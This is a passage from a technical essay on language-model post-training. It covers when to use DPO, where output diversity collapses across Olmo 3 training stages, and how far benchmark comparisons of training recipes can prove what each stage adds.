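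Models that skip DPO can still train on preferences. Rufus-Air and ZAYA1-8B both do so online in their last stage, which leaves the policy less time to exploit the reward model. Putting preferences last also means that no later stage can change the model's style. In Olmo 3, preference training came before a long run of training on mostly checkable rewards, and the gain in judged chat was lost during that run.

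DPO is most useful when a team has a stronger model's answers but too little compute for much sampling. A team can more easily skip it if it has a good checker and enough compute for long runs, or a teacher that can score the model's own answers. In Olmo 3's comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about two points lower on average without DPO, and some of that difference could be noise.

### Where answers lose their variety

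Benchmark averages don't measure whether a model still gives varied answers. Variety matters for creative writing, contested questions, and methods that sample many solutions and choose the best. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

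Their main measure converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs. A score of zero means that all 16 answers have the same meaning. They also use the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers there are. It starts from a table of the similarities between every two answers, divided by the number of answers, and takes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one:

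$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If the sixteen answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. The next table shows how the average distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
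| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

The RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of its variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't narrow a model much by itself. Think lost most of its variety during SFT on reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which left little for the later stages to remove. Instruct lost more at DPO.

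SFT doesn't always reduce variety either. Instruct's SFT stage, which used broader data, started from Think's SFT checkpoint and raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data largely determines at which stage variety is lost. The evidence is consistent with this, but Think and Instruct also differ in their starting points and in whether they write out their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

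Making the Think models answer without reasoning left variety about the same, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The narrowing is therefore in the models' weights and doesn't come from reasoning before answering.

The outputs lose diversity in meaning more than in wording. On a story-writing task, Think used more varied word sequences than the base model, but its stories were much closer to one another in meaning. A judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Think lost the most diversity, nearly 80%, on a set of questions about contested values and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

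Some of the drop in variety was desirable, because the base model's answers varied partly in the mistakes they made. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained when comparing correct answers alone. On IFEval, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety there was among correct answers.

A model's outputs can also become less varied without the model solving fewer problems. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO made Think's token choices more predictable but increased its chance of getting at least one right answer in up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem. A developer who plans to sample many solutions should measure that chance directly.

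### What a published recipe can prove

Models trained from the same base provide one of the more informative comparisons. GLM-4.5-Air, INTELLECT-3 and Rufus-Air all started from the same 106-billion-parameter model, and Chang and colleagues tested all three with the same software:

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| GPQA | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
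| IFBench | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |

The differences in mathematics and science are small, but those in instruction following and tool use are very large. Since the base model is the same, post-training must be responsible. The comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the three recipes differ in their data, compute, algorithms and order of stages.

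Scores from before and after a stage are limited evidence of what the stage adds, because a gain combines the effects of the stage's loss, prompts and reward, and depends on the earlier stages. Measurement error can also be as large as the gain. Chang and colleagues tested one SFT checkpoint on AIME 2025 more than once under the same conditions, and the scores differed by 4.6 points. Another checkpoint scored 71.1 on GPQA in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. The coding agent stage's gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller than either difference, at 2.2 points, and it had disappeared by the final model.

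Chang and colleagues made a much more convincing comparison while training the search agent, because they changed only whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 over the run without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it, and were higher without it at every matching checkpoint. They attribute this to the judge, which gives partial credit and makes mistakes. If one answer out of 16 scores 0.1 and the rest score 0, the division gives it the same advantage as a fully correct answer in a group of failures, so a small grading error can affect training as much as a real success.

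Few published recipes test the order of their stages. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following training worked better after reasoning training than straight after SFT, perhaps because the model has to reason about several constraints at once. They claim only that their order worked, not that it is the best one. Ettinger and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it. They didn't test DPO after reinforcement learning, which would have shown whether a late preference stage can keep the gain in chat that Olmo 3 lost.
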